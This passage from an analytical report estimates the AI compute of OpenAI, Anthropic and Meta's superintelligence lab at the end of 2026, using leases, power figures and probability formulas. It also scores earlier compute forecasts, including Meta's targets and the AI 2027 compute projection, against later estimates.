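| SpaceX | 0.7 to 1.2 GW |
| First part of the TPU lease | 0.3 GW |
| Total | 3.4 to 3.9 GW |

The SpaceX line is the full monthly fee of $3.1 billion divided by the $30 to $50 million per megawatt that Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos expect SpaceX to charge per year. The total leaves out new capacity from Microsoft, CoreWeave and Google's ordinary cloud service, because there is no public figure for how much of it started in 2026. Those three would have to supply another 1.1 to 1.6 GW for Anthropic to reach 5 GW. Amazon may also miss its target, which would lower the total.

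Anthropic's spending implies a similar total. Its third-quarter bill was enough to pay for roughly 1.9 to 2.5 million H100e in mid-August. If its compute was growing fourfold a year, it would reach 3.2 to 4.2 million H100e by the end of December.

The best middle estimate for Anthropic therefore seems to be about 4 GW and 3.7 million H100e. Anthropic would have only about 2.5 million H100e if the 3.5 GW that Muppidi and Huang report is facility power, and 5.7 million if the highest forecast, 6 GW, is right.

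### Leases of running chips

New data centres take years to plan and build, so an analyst can usually see them coming. A lease of chips that are already running can change companies' totals within weeks, without changing the number of chips in the world. Anthropic's first lease from SpaceX ramped up during May and June 2026, according to the SpaceX filing that Willison (2026) quotes. By mid-2026, Epoch AI had moved about 280,000 H100e from SpaceX's own AI lab to Anthropic in its estimates.

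A projection made in January from contracts or building sites could not have included this capacity for Anthropic. Another such deal could still happen at short notice. Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos report that SpaceX offers large blocks of compute three to five months after an order. They expect SpaceX's capacity to grow from 2 GW at the end of 2026 to about 10 GW a year later, much of it for sale.

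Anthropic can lose the same chips almost as quickly, on 90 days' notice, but not before 2027. A projection for December 2027 therefore has to include that risk.

A lease between two labs changes the gap between them by twice the leased amount. If Meta moved the 240,000 H100e in SemiAnalysis's suggested lease from MSL to Anthropic, the gap between the two labs would change by 480,000 H100e.

### Meta: no public forecast

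Nobody has published a figure for MSL's compute at the end of 2026, in H100e or in gigawatts. SemiAnalysis sells its projected figures to subscribers and has made only a ranking public. Kan and colleagues projected in July that Meta as a whole would have more AI compute than either OpenAI or Anthropic by the end of the year, and that MSL's training compute would be "comparable" to OpenAI's and Anthropic's even if MSL got only certain large sites.

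We can estimate a rough range from Meta's purchases. Meta bought about 1.48 million H100e in 2025, and Meta (2026) expects its capital expenditure to roughly double in 2026. In the middle case below, chip purchases also double. In the low case, they rise by only 50%, because more of the money goes into buildings and expensive memory. In the high case, chip spending doubles and each dollar buys 30% more compute, which is the usual yearly improvement according to Epoch AI.

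| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owned at the end of 2025 | 2.3 million | 2.3 million | 2.3 million |
| Bought in 2026 | 2.2 million | 3.0 million | 3.8 million |
| Share running, with a lag of one quarter | 85% | 81% | 78% |
| Running at the end of 2026 | 3.8 million | 4.3 million | 4.8 million |
| MSL's share | 35% | 55% | 75% |
| Rented from cloud companies | 0.2 million | 0.4 million | 0.8 million |
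| MSL's total | 1.5 million | 2.8 million | 4.4 million |

Meta plans to add 3.5 GW during 2026, which is enough for these totals. If all of it powered AI chips at 1,100 H100e per megawatt, Meta's running fleet would reach 5.6 million H100e, or 4.7 million if the 3.5 GW is facility power. Some of the power is for ordinary servers, so the high case is close to the most that this plan allows.

MSL's share is still a guess, and it would be above 55% if Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues are right about where Meta's new capacity goes. MSL also seems to need more compute. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada used its Muse agent in the first six weeks, and the computing power it requires is one reason Meta hasn't launched it worldwide, according to The Business Times' *Meta boosts bet on AI with spending outlook, new stock class* (2026). This demand gives Meta a reason to move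 chips to MSL, but also suggests MSL didn't have plenty to spare in October.

In the middle case, Meta as a whole has 4.7 million H100e, including rented chips, which is less than the 6.0 million projected for OpenAI. SemiAnalysis must therefore expect Meta to have more than projected here, or OpenAI to have less. Its statement about training compute is easier to reconcile with the table. If OpenAI still uses half its fleet to serve customers, it would have about 3.0 million H100e for research and training. MSL, with a total of 2.8 million, could come close to that if it used nearly all of its compute for research and training.

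### Forecasts for 2027 and later

OpenAI's memo projected that Anthropic would have 7 to 8 GW at the end of 2027, in line with Anthropic's reported aim of doubling its 3.5 GW. Measured AI projects 9.5 GW for the same date and more than 15 GW for 2028. The 2028 figure is about as much as Anthropic had contracted by October 2026, so nearly every contract would have to deliver its full capacity by 2028, although the TPUs from Broadcom are due to keep arriving until 2031.

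OpenAI's plans imply that its growth will slow sharply. If it has 12 GW at the end of 2027 and 30 GW at the end of 2030, its power will grow by about 36% a year between those dates, after more than tripling in 2025. It had identified over 8 GW of the 30 GW by April 2026, and a source told Kim that it was looking at another 14 GW. Later that month OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of 10 GW in the United States, and The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal* reports that it had contracted 3 GW of that in the previous 90 days.

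Some analysts expect Anthropic to have secured 30 GW by 2030 as well, according to Better Data Center Project. "Secured" again includes capacity that isn't running.

### The chance that one lab leads

Two ranges that overlap don't show how likely it is that the lab with the lower estimate is really ahead. A standard formula gives an approximate answer:

P(A > B) = Φ[(ln A − ln B) / √(σA² + σB² − 2ρσAσB)]

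P(A > B) is the probability that lab A has more compute than lab B. On the right-hand side, A and B are the median estimates for the two labs, and ln is the natural logarithm. The formula uses logarithms because errors in these estimates are closer to a percentage of the estimate, such as 30% too high or too low, than to a fixed number of chips.

σA and σB measure how uncertain each estimate is. For a 90% interval,

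σ = ln(top of interval ÷ bottom of interval) ÷ 3.29

The 3.29 is the width of a 90% range in standard deviations, since 90% of a bell curve lies within 1.645 standard deviations of the middle. ρ is the correlation between the two errors. It is 0 if they are independent, 1 if they always move together, and negative if one estimate tends to be too high when the other is too low. Φ turns the result into a probability by giving the share of a standard bell curve that lies below it, so Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(−1.39) is about 8%.

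The September 2026 medians and intervals from Epoch AI give a σ of 0.170 for OpenAI, 0.217 for Anthropic and 0.302 for MSL at the end of 2025. With independent errors, the chance that Anthropic had more compute than OpenAI is

Φ[(ln 1.190 − ln 1.743) / √(0.217² + 0.170²)] = Φ(−0.382 / 0.275) = Φ(−1.39) ≈ 8%

The next table also covers the end of 2026. It uses the ranges worked out above: 4 to 8 million H100e for OpenAI (middle value 6.0 million), 2.5 to 5.7 million for Anthropic (3.7 million) and 1.5 to 4.4 million for MSL (2.8 million). Treating these ranges as 90% intervals is a judgement, not the output of a model.

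| Event | End of 2025, ρ = 0 | End of 2025, ρ = 0.5 | End of 2026, ρ = 0 | End of 2026, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic exceeds OpenAI | 8% | 3% | 7% | 2% |
| MSL exceeds OpenAI | 5% | 2% | 3% | Under 1% |
| MSL exceeds Anthropic | 32% | 25% | 25% | 17% |

If the errors in two estimates are positively correlated, the company with the higher estimate is more likely to be ahead, because an error that raises or lowers both estimates leaves their order unchanged. The errors for OpenAI and Anthropic are probably correlated to some degree, since both estimates use power figures from OpenAI and the same assumptions about Nvidia's servers. Epoch AI doesn't publish a value for the correlation, ρ, so 0.5 is only an illustration. But Epoch calls it almost certain that OpenAI was well ahead of Anthropic in 2025, which fits a 3% chance that the order is wrong better than an 8% chance.

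The formula also assumes that each estimate is equally uncertain in both directions on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's interval for 2025 extends further down than up, because the 1.9 GW may be facility power. Calculating OpenAI's σ from only the lower half of that interval raises Anthropic's chance from 8% to 10%.

### Which inputs decide the ranking

Anthropic's chance of leading at the end of 2026 depends mostly on how much electrical power it has. If Measured AI's 5 GW figure refers to IT power, Anthropic's middle estimate rises to 4.7 million H100e. Its chance of having more compute than OpenAI then rises from 7% to 23%, assuming the errors in the two companies' estimates are independent.

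The definition of power matters a lot if it differs between the labs. Suppose the forecasts of 5 to 6 GW for OpenAI are facility power, while Anthropic's 4 GW is IT power. At a ratio of facility to IT power of 1.3, OpenAI's middle estimate drops to 4.5 million H100e, and Anthropic's chance of being ahead rises to 28%. If both forecasts are facility power, Anthropic's estimate also drops, to 2.8 million, and its chance returns to 8%. An analyst ranking the two labs should therefore check that both forecasts use the same definition before finding out which one it is.

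Similarly, industry-wide delays would barely change the ratio of Anthropic's compute to OpenAI's. If both labs received only 80% of the capacity they expected to add in 2026, OpenAI would have 5.1 million H100e and Anthropic 3.2 million. Both totals would be about 14% lower, but Anthropic would still have 62% as much as OpenAI. A delay at Amazon alone would mainly reduce Anthropic's total.

MSL's estimate depends most on its share of Meta's chips. With Meta's other inputs in the middle case, a share of 75% gives MSL 3.6 million H100e, almost level with Anthropic, while a share of 35% gives it 1.9 million. An error in Meta's share of Nvidia's sales matters less, but it does affect the comparison with Anthropic, because Anthropic's estimate doesn't depend on those sales.

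Errors can also be negatively correlated, for instance if an analyst doesn't know whether Meta has leased 240,000 H100e of MSL's compute to Anthropic. Counting that compute for the wrong lab makes one estimate too high and the other too low. With a correlation of −0.5, MSL's chance of exceeding Anthropic at the end of 2026 rises from 25% to 29%. If the analyst learns that Meta did lease it, the chance falls to about 15%.

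## How earlier projections turned out

Most forecasts of a company's total AI compute for the end of 2024 and the end of 2025 came within about 30% of later estimates. In the worst misses, the forecaster had counted a large new site well before its chips were running.

The table covers Meta's own targets, an independent analyst's tally of chip stocks posted on a forum in late 2024, another analyst's forum comments from early 2025, and the projections in *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) for AI 2027, a scenario of very fast AI progress. A positive error means the forecast was too high. Apart from capex, the later figures are Epoch AI's medians or calculations from them.

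| Forecast | Date | Claim | Later figure | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | January 2024 | Almost 600,000 H100e at the end of 2024 | 829,000 owned, 562,000 running | −28% or +7% |
| Meta | January 2025 | More than 1.3 million GPUs at the end of 2025 | Roughly 1.3 to 1.6 million bought, 1.0 to 1.2 million running | Met only if bought chips count |
| Meta | January 2025 | About 1 GW brought online in 2025 | About 1.1 GW | −10% |
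| Meta | January 2025 | Capex of $60 to $65 billion in 2025 | $72 billion | −17% to −10% |
| Forum tally | Late 2024 | Meta owns about 2.1 million H100e at the end of 2025 | 2.31 million | −9% |
| Forum comments | Early 2025 | 500,000 to 750,000 H100e at Abilene at the end of 2025 | About 250,000 | Two to three times too high |
| Forum comments | Early 2025 | 250,000 H100e in Anthropic's Trainium2 cluster a few months into 2025 | 300,000 in June 2025 | About right, perhaps slightly early |
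| Dean | April 2025 | OpenAI had 460,000 H100e at the end of 2024 | 386,000 | +19% |
| Dean | April 2025 | Anthropic had 360,000 H100e at the end of 2024 | 209,000 | +72% |
| Dean | April 2025 | Meta gains 1.6 million H100e in 2025 | 1.48 million | +8% |
| Dean | April 2025 | The leading lab averages 1 million H100e during 2025 | 0.90 million (OpenAI) | +11% |
| Dean | April 2025 | 18 million H100e worldwide at the end of 2025 | About 20 million sold | −10% |

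### Meta's targets

In January 2024 Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have 350,000 H100s by the end of the year and "almost 600,000 H100s equivalents of compute if you include other GPUs" (Tom's Hardware, *Meta will have 350,000 of Nvidia's fastest AI GPUs*). Meta (2024) repeated both figures in March. Neither Zuckerberg nor Meta specified whether the chips had to be running. Meta seems to have bought far more than 600,000 H100e by December, but only about 562,000 were in service, so the projection was close if he meant working capacity.

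A year later, Zuckerberg set three targets for 2025. Bloomberg's *Zuckerberg Says Meta to Spend Up to $65B on AI* (2025) reports two of them: about a gigawatt of new computing power and more than 1.3 million GPUs by the end of the year. The third was capex of $60 to $65 billion, up from $38 to $40 billion in 2024 according to Fortune (2025).

The GPU target is hard to score because it counts an H100 and a Blackwell as one GPU each. Meta owned about 1.84 million H100e of Nvidia chips at the end of 2025. If it had the same mix as OpenAI, about three Hoppers for every two Blackwells, each GPU was worth 1.6 H100e on average, and Meta had 1.14 million Nvidia GPUs. Its AMD chips added another 460,000 H100e, which could be 180,000 to 460,000 GPUs, depending on the model. In total, Meta had bought 1.3 to 1.6 million GPUs, and about three-quarters of them were running.

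The gigawatt target was also close to the result. Meta's running fleet grew by about 1.16 million H100e in 2025. If that growth averaged 1,040 H100e per megawatt, as OpenAI's did that year, it needed 1.1 GW of IT power. Meta missed its capex target by a wider margin, spending more than planned.

### A tally from late 2024

The author of the forum tally started from Nvidia's expected output and divided it among the big buyers. He assumed that Microsoft would receive 850,000 Blackwells in 2025, that Meta would keep spending about 80% as much as Microsoft, and that a Blackwell was worth 2.2 H100s. For Meta, that implies

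600,000 + 0.8 × 850,000 × 2.2 ≈ 2.1 million H100e

at the end of 2025, against a later estimate of 2.31 million. The purchases in this sum, 1.50 million H100e, are within 2% of the later estimate of 1.48 million. Nearly all of the error came from the starting stock of 600,000, which the author took from Zuckerberg.

Some of that accuracy was luck. The tally's 1.50 million counts only Nvidia's Blackwells, whereas the 1.48 million includes Hoppers and AMD chips. Meta's Nvidia purchases came to about 1.24 million H100e, so the tally was 21% too high for the part it modelled.

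The same author's figures were close for Google but too high for xAI, now SpaceXAI. He put Google at 1.0 to 1.5 million H100e at the end of 2024, and Epoch AI now estimates 1.36 million. He expected xAI to have 200,000 to 400,000 Blackwells by the end of 2025, after Elon Musk promised a cluster of 300,000 for that summer, but it probably had about 140,000. Dean also relied on Musk, using his announcement of $30 billion in spending on servers, and expected xAI to gain 1.3 million H100e in 2025. It gained a little over 400,000.

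### Abilene and the Trainium cluster

The forum comments of early 2025 were about single training sites. Their author expected OpenAI to have 400 to 600 MW of GB200s, or 200,000 to 300,000 chips, at Abilene by the end of the year. Abilene had 206 MW of IT power and about 100,000 chips by then.

The forecast looks better if the error is measured in time. Abilene passed 400 MW in late May 2026, when its third and fourth buildings started, and Oracle had delivered 618 MW by 10 September. The site was about five months late for the low end of the range and up to eight months late for the high end. The site's planned total was also about right. The Financial Times had reported in 2025 that Oracle would buy 400,000 GB200s for Abilene, and the finished campus has room for roughly that many.

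In April 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Abilene had 590 MW and about 510,000 H100e as of March, which would have meant the site reached the low end of this forecast only three months late. Then Oracle revealed that only 200 MW was operational, and Epoch moved its date for the next two buildings to May.

The comments on Anthropic were more accurate. The author expected a cluster of 400,000 Trainium2 chips to be in service "a few months into 2025", and Epoch AI estimates that the Indiana campus had about 457,000 running in June. That figure would have been far too low as a year-end forecast, since the campus reached about 719,000 chips in December, but the author called Anthropic's position at the end of 2025 "less clear" and gave no number for it.

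At the end of 2025, Anthropic's site was almost twice as large as OpenAI's Abilene site, although anyone comparing the two beforehand would have expected OpenAI's to be two or three times as large. OpenAI still had more compute in total because Abilene was only a small part of its fleet.

### The forecast behind AI 2027

Dean started from the supply of advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, which he expected to limit chip production. He predicted that the world's stock of AI compute would grow 2.25-fold a year, then divided it among owners and users. His figures for the end of 2024 were estimates of the recent past, so his projection for Anthropic began with a 72% error.

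The Trainium2 cluster explains that error. Dean wrote that much of Anthropic's compute had recently come from 400,000 Trainium2 chips. These would be equivalent to about 260,000 H100e, more than the later estimate of Anthropic's entire fleet at the end of 2024. Dean seems to have counted the chips about half a year before they were ready.

When fleets grow this fast, a small error in timing becomes a large error in size. If growth is steady,

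months early = 12 × ln(forecast ÷ later figure) ÷ ln(growth per year)

Anthropic's compute grew 5.7-fold in 2025, so it passed 360,000 H100e less than four months after the date Dean gave. OpenAI passed 460,000 about six weeks after its projected date. Projections that are consistently four months early would overestimate compute by 79% for a lab growing 5.7-fold a year, but by only 9% for a company growing 30% a year.

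Dean's projections for 2025 were closer, though how close depends on which of his tables is used. One gives the leading lab's compute spending as $12.5 billion, and another gives $16 billion. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion, so the first figure was 23% too low and the second 2% too low.

Dean expected the leading lab to average 4 million H100e during 2026. OpenAI started the year with 1.74 million, so it would need about 7.6 million by the end of the year to reach that average, which is near the top of the plausible range. Dean's projection of 40 million worldwide at the end of 2026 looks too low. Sales had reached 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI expects that total to triple to 60 million by the end of 2026. Dean may therefore have underestimated chip production and overestimated how quickly the leading lab's share would grow.

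Dean forecasts that the leading lab will have 15 to 20 million H100e and about 10 GW of power at the end of 2027. One of these figures could prove more accurate than the other. The power figure is close to OpenAI's own plan for that year. But 10 GW of GB200s would supply only 12 million H100e, even if all of it were IT power. Reaching 15 million with 10 GW would require a fleet made up largely of newer, more efficient chips.

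### OpenAI's forecast for Anthropic

In its April 2026 memo to investors, reported by Kim, OpenAI predicted that Anthropic would have 3 to 4 GW at the end of 2026 and 7 to 8 GW at the end of 2027. Most forecasts since then have been higher. By May, third parties cited by Epoch AI expected 5 to 6 GW for 2026.

Anthropic signed its large deals with Amazon, SpaceX and AMD after the memo. It expected the Amazon deal to bring nearly 1 GW of Trainium online by the end of 2026. OpenAI must have known about at least some of Anthropic's deals, though, because Anthropic had announced its 3.5 GW deal with Google and Broadcom in the same week as the memo, according to Quartz.

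OpenAI's 2026 forecast for Anthropic may turn out right because of capacity from SpaceX, which OpenAI didn't foresee. Anthropic's publicly known sources should supply 3.4 to 3.9 GW at the end of December, which is inside OpenAI's range, but 0.7 to 1.2 GW of that comes from SpaceX. Without it, the known sources add up to only 2.7 GW, and Anthropic would have needed more from Google, Microsoft or CoreWeave to reach even 3 GW.

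In October 2025 Anthropic forecast that a deal for up to a million TPUs would bring "well over a gigawatt" online in 2026, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic inks multibillion-dollar deal with Google for AI chips*. If both Google and Amazon deliver a gigawatt on time, Anthropic will have about 3.4 GW without SpaceX and 4.1 to 4.6 GW with it. OpenAI's range would then be too low. Lake Mariner, the one large TPU site known to serve Anthropic, had only about 0.3 GW at the end of October. The rest could be in Google's own data centres, where outsiders can't tell which customer uses which chips.

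Nobody can score either forecast yet, even roughly. The identified sites that Anthropic uses, including those it leases from SpaceX, come to between 2.0 and 2.5 GW, which is compatible with a total of either 3 GW or 5 GW. Anthropic's fourth-quarter accounts will help, but some chips cost three times as much to rent as others, so nobody will be able to tell from its bill whether it uses 3.5 GW or 4.5 GW. The result for OpenAI also depends on whether the forecast is measured in IT power or facility power. A fleet with 4 GW of IT power needs about 5.2 GW of facility power, so the same chips could meet OpenAI's forecast or fall well short of it.

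In the memo, OpenAI also called its own ramp "materially ahead and widening" compared with Anthropic's. OpenAI led by 0.5 GW at the end of 2025. If OpenAI has 5.5 GW and Anthropic has 4 GW at the end of 2026, its lead will have grown to 1.5 GW, but it will still have about 1.4 times as much power as Anthropic.

The forecast of 7 to 8 GW for the end of 2027 requires Anthropic to add 3 to 4 GW in one year. The TPUs from Broadcom, the AMD chips and the later parts of the Amazon deal could supply more than that if they arrive early in their contract periods. However, Anthropic could lose up to 1.2 GW if either side ends the SpaceX leases. The forecast is therefore reasonable, but the contracts do not guarantee it.

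### OpenAI's changing spending plans

OpenAI told investors in February 2026 that it aimed to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030, and described this as scaling back its earlier ambitions. In April, Bloomberg still reported a plan to spend around $600 billion on chips and data centres, according to Quartz. But a presentation that OpenAI prepared in July for a computing deal put the total for 2026 to 2030 at $856 billion, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026).

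That is a 43% increase in five months. Part of it may come from a change of definition, since the February figure was for compute and the July figure was for computing power and infrastructure. The audiences also differed, as investors in February had reason to worry about overspending, while a supplier negotiating a deal would prefer a customer with large plans.

The projected cash burn, by contrast, fell from about $305 billion in May to $278 billion in July. Stan explains that partners finance much of the construction, so OpenAI can plan more compute while paying less of the cost up front. Cash burn is therefore a poor guide to how many chips OpenAI will have.

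A large revision to a five-year spending total can have little effect on the projection for the next 31 December. Suppose OpenAI's $600 billion and $856 billion plans both cover 2026 to 2030, and both start with $50 billion in 2026 and grow at a steady rate. The $600 billion plan requires growth of about 45% a year, and the $856 billion plan about 65%. Spending in 2027 would be $72 billion or $82 billion, a difference of 13%. The difference would be much larger by 2030, when spending would be $220 billion or $366 billion.

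The real July plan probably has more spending in the early years than this, because a 2030 bill of $366 billion would exceed the $350 billion of revenue OpenAI projects for that year. The extra money would then raise compute in 2027 and 2028 by more than 13%, but it would still hardly change the number of chips running at the end of 2026.

Plans for a single year have been more accurate. Dean cites a report that OpenAI expected $5.4 billion in computing costs for 2024. OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion, so the plan was 21% too low. For 2025, the reported plan of 2.4 GW was 26% above the 1.9 GW that OpenAI later disclosed, unless the plan was in facility power. Anthropic reportedly planned to spend around $6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026, and its filings show about $5.6 billion. An analyst who uses a company's plan for the coming year should probably allow for an error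 of about 25% either way. OpenAI's dollar plans for 2030 are better evidence of what it currently hopes to finance than of what it will spend.

### Scoring forecasts against estimates

The errors in H100e are all less certain than they look in the table, because nobody has counted the chips. Using the two ends of Epoch AI's 90% interval instead of the median gives a range for the error in each of Dean's estimates for the end of 2024. The figure for Meta's frontier lab is 30% of the 1.1 million H100e that Dean thought Meta owned.

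| Lab | Dean's figure | Later interval | Possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 460,000 | 276,000–485,000 | −5% to +67% |
| Anthropic | 360,000 | 145,000–298,000 | +21% to +148% |
| Meta's frontier lab | 330,000 | 124,000–480,000 | −31% to +166% |

Only the figure for Anthropic is clearly wrong. Any forecast for Meta's lab from 124,000 to 480,000 would have passed.

The conclusion about Anthropic has some independent support. Epoch's estimate relies on a press report that the company spent $2.5 billion on compute in 2024. According to *Anthropic's IPO filings* (Reuters), the draft prospectus showed compute spending of $7.33 billion in 2025, three times the 2024 figure, which implies about $2.4 billion for 2024. If Anthropic had 360,000 H100e at the end of 2024, it was paying only $1.00 to $1.27 an hour for each, when H100s rented for over $2.

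#### Forecasts that become evidence

A forecast can also influence the estimate later used to score it. The clearest example is the forum tally, which uses Zuckerberg's forecast of 600,000 as Meta's actual figure for the end of 2024. Meta's forecast would therefore score perfectly against the tally. The tally's estimate for Microsoft, 750,000 to 900,000, also depends on that forecast, because it adds 25 to 50% to Meta's figure based on revenue shares.

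Epoch AI's estimate is less circular because it rests mainly on how analysts at Bloomberg and Omdia divided Nvidia's revenue, although Zuckerberg's numbers had been available to those analysts since January 2024. Epoch AI states that it has no independent confirmation of Meta's goal. It notes that its figure for Meta's Nvidia chips, 603,000 H100e, matches the forecast, but Zuckerberg's 600,000 included other makers' GPUs, so the agreement is weaker than it looks. A match like this can still make a modeller less inclined to look for mistakes.

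Epoch may have misread the forecast as well. It says Meta planned to buy 340,000 Hoppers in 2024, which would have been about 12.5% of Nvidia's Hopper sales. But Meta forecast that it would have 350,000 H100s in total by the end of the year, and Omdia's data suggest that it already had about 150,000. Meta would then have needed to buy only about 200,000 more, or about 7% of sales. That is less than the 11% share of Nvidia's data centre revenue that Epoch uses for Meta, so 829,000 may be somewhat high.

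The narrower target of 350,000 H100s is easier to check. Omdia's 150,000, plus the 224,000 it estimates Meta bought in 2024, makes 374,000. Zuckerberg's figure was 6% below that total.

A forecast will tend to look better when the scorer uses the same kind of evidence as the forecaster, even if the scorer doesn't reuse the forecaster's numbers. Dean estimated OpenAI's compute at 460,000 H100e from its reported costs. That is 19% above Epoch's estimate from power, but 9% below Epoch's alternative estimate of 506,000, which also starts from reported spending.

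OpenAI's forecast for Anthropic could have the same problem. Epoch's estimate for the end of 2025 starts from OpenAI's figure of 1.4 GW. Muppidi and Huang put Anthropic at more than 3.5 GW in 2026, the middle of OpenAI's range for that year, and then at 7 GW, the bottom of its range for 2027. These figures may come from Anthropic, in which case they support the memo, or from the memo itself.

### Errors in the ratio between labs

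People often trust a comparison between two labs more than either total, on the grounds that a shared mistake cancels out. The error in a ratio is

(1 + error for lab A) ÷ (1 + error for lab B) − 1

so it is small when the two errors are similar, and larger than either when they have opposite signs. The table applies this to Dean's figures for the end of 2024 and to the forum tally's figures for compute spending that year, about $2 billion for Anthropic and $7 billion for OpenAI.

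| Ratio (lab A ÷ lab B) | Error for lab A | Error for lab B | Error in the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic ÷ OpenAI (Dean) | +72% | +19% | +45% |
| Meta's lab ÷ OpenAI (Dean) | +33% | +19% | +12% |
| Meta's lab ÷ Anthropic (Dean) | +33% | +72% | −23% |
| Anthropic ÷ OpenAI (tally, spending) | −20% | +3% | −22% |

All three of Dean's totals were too high, so the errors partly canceled in his ratios involving Meta's lab, and each of those ratios was more accurate than either total used to calculate it. But his ratio of Anthropic to OpenAI was less accurate than his total for OpenAI, and the tally's ratio was less accurate than either of its totals.

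Even these results depend on the choice of later estimate. If OpenAI had 506,000 H100e at the end of 2024, as estimated from its spending, Dean's error for OpenAI becomes −9% and his ratio of Anthropic's compute to OpenAI's is 90% too high, a larger error than in either total.

Errors don't cancel out when they affect only one lab. Dean counted the Trainium2 cluster too early, which raised only the figure for Anthropic, and the delay at Abilene affected only OpenAI. Such errors can also change the labs' order. Dean ranked Anthropic ahead of Meta's frontier lab at the end of 2024, while Epoch's median estimates were 248,000 H100e for Meta's lab and 209,000 for Anthropic. Because the intervals around these medians are wide, the chance that Meta's lab was ahead is only about 64%, assuming independent errors.
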